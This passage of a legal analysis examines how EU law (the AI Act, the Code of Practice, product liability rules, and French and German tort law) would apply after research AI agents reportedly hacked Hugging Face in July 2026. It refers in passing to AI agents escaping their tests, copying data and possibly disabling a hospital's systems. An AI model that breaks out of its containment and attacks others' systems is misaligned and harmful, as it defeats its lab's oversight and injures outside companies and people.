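The cybersecurity duty mainly requires a lab to protect the model from thieves. A lab's duty to protect other people from the model comes from the requirement to reduce systemic risks, and a single break-in at one company may not be a systemic risk.

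The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit this definition, although it might if the agents had exposed personal data in breach of EU law.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires companies that sign it to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. Signatories have five days to send a first report after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI, a signatory, says it learned of its models' involvement in the attack on 20 July 2026, so if the Code applied to those models, a report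 was due by 25 July. Nothing public shows whether the company sent one.

### What the Code adds on automated research

The Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it in their evaluations. In a Model Report, they must describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including any help from other AI. They may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

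The companies make most of these judgements themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that a signatory sets its own risk levels and decides what counts as acceptable. It has to update a Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has gained new tools, but the company decides which changes are material. A series of small changes could therefore go unreported, as under California's law.

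Model Reports are also tied to placing a model on the market. If a court read "market" narrowly, the Commission would receive the lab's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, but not detailed evaluations of a model that stayed inside the lab, even if those evaluations could have predicted an accident.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are mandatory. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate another adequate way to comply. Signing doesn't give a company immunity, but the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

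OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to meet the duties in the AI Act, and so would any signatory that left the Code. Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause training and have no further obligation under it, but it would still have to comply with Article 55 of the Act.

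### The Commission's powers and fines

According to EUbusiness, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The Hugging Face attack ended 20 days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. A lab fined for conduct in July could object that the Commission had no such power at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if a violation continued into August, for example if a lab still hadn't reported a serious incident.

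The Commission can now demand documents, question a lab about its internal testing and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If a lab offers to reduce a systemic risk while the two sides are discussing possible measures, the Commission can make that offer legally binding under Article 93.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission doesn't have to show that a lab broke the rules on purpose, because carelessness is enough. It can also fine a lab for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

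The powers are less suited to an internal model. The Commission can restrict a model's sale or order a recall, but neither has any effect on a model that never left the lab. It can also require safeguards, which might include physical isolation during hacking tests, but only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It also has to know that the model exists. EU whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the Act, and an independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the panel must also find out about the model first.

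The Commission isn't known to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model by early December. It had held the power to do so for only four months, and it has to send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response before imposing a fine.

### Why the new product liability rules would not pay for the hack

The AI Act gives a hacked company no right to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, looks more promising. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. To claim from the manufacturer, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product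 was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

Hugging Face would still almost certainly recover nothing under it. The table shows why, and most of the answers would be the same for any company that a research model hacked.

| Condition | The directive's rule | Hugging Face's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Only individuals have a claim of their own | It is a company |
| Harm to people | Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Nobody is known to have been hurt |
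| Harm to property | Covered unless the property is used exclusively for work | The servers were for business |
| Harm to data | Destruction or corruption of data not used for work | The agents mostly copied business data |
| Date | Products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026 | The attack was in July 2026 |
| Marketing or use | The manufacturer must have marketed the product or put it into service | Disputable for the research model |

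A lab might meet the last condition by using a new research model in its Paris office, because the directive's definition of putting into service includes the first commercial use in the EU of a product that has never been on the market. The rules on claimants and losses would still exclude a hacked company, whether or not the lab had sold the model.

Some injured people could still sue under the directive. Suppose an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient was injured because doctors couldn't see her records. If the model met the conditions on date and use, the patient could sue the lab. She would have to show that the model wasn't as safe as people were entitled to expect, and the lab might argue that nobody expects a hacking model in a test to be safe. She could answer that people are entitled to expect the model to stay inside the test. The hospital couldn't use the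 directive to recover the cost of repairing its systems.

People whose private data leaked would also need another legal basis for a claim, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data but not its disclosure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of its rules. If the regulation applied to the lab's conduct, it could help individual users of a hacked service. It would not help the company running the service, because it protects personal data rather than trade secrets.

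### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national law

In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the remaining cases. It would have covered claims based on fault, including those by companies. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what its AI did, unless the defendant showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

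The proposal might have helped a company like Hugging Face a little. Its disclosure rule covered high-risk systems, and a research agent usually isn't one. For other systems, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The harder questions for Hugging Face would have been whether OpenAI was careless and which losses it had to pay for. The proposal left both largely to national law and to duties in other EU rules.

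A hacked company's claim therefore still depends mostly on national law. EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so the outcome may depend on which country that is. French law is relatively favourable to claimants because its general rule on fault can cover purely financial loss. France also holds whoever controls a thing liable for the harm it causes, even without proof of carelessness, though it is debatable whether that rule extends to software.

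German law is stricter because its main rule on negligence protects life, health, property and similar rights, but doesn't cover purely financial loss. German courts have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that held it, so a company whose files were wiped would have a better claim than one whose files were only copied.

The AI Act could still help a claimant in these cases. A French court would probably accept a breach of Article 55 as evidence of fault. In Germany, a defendant who breaks a law can be liable for purely financial loss, but only if that law exists to protect people in the claimant's position. A lab would argue that Article 55 addresses systemic risks to the EU as a whole and wasn't written to protect the owner of a particular server.
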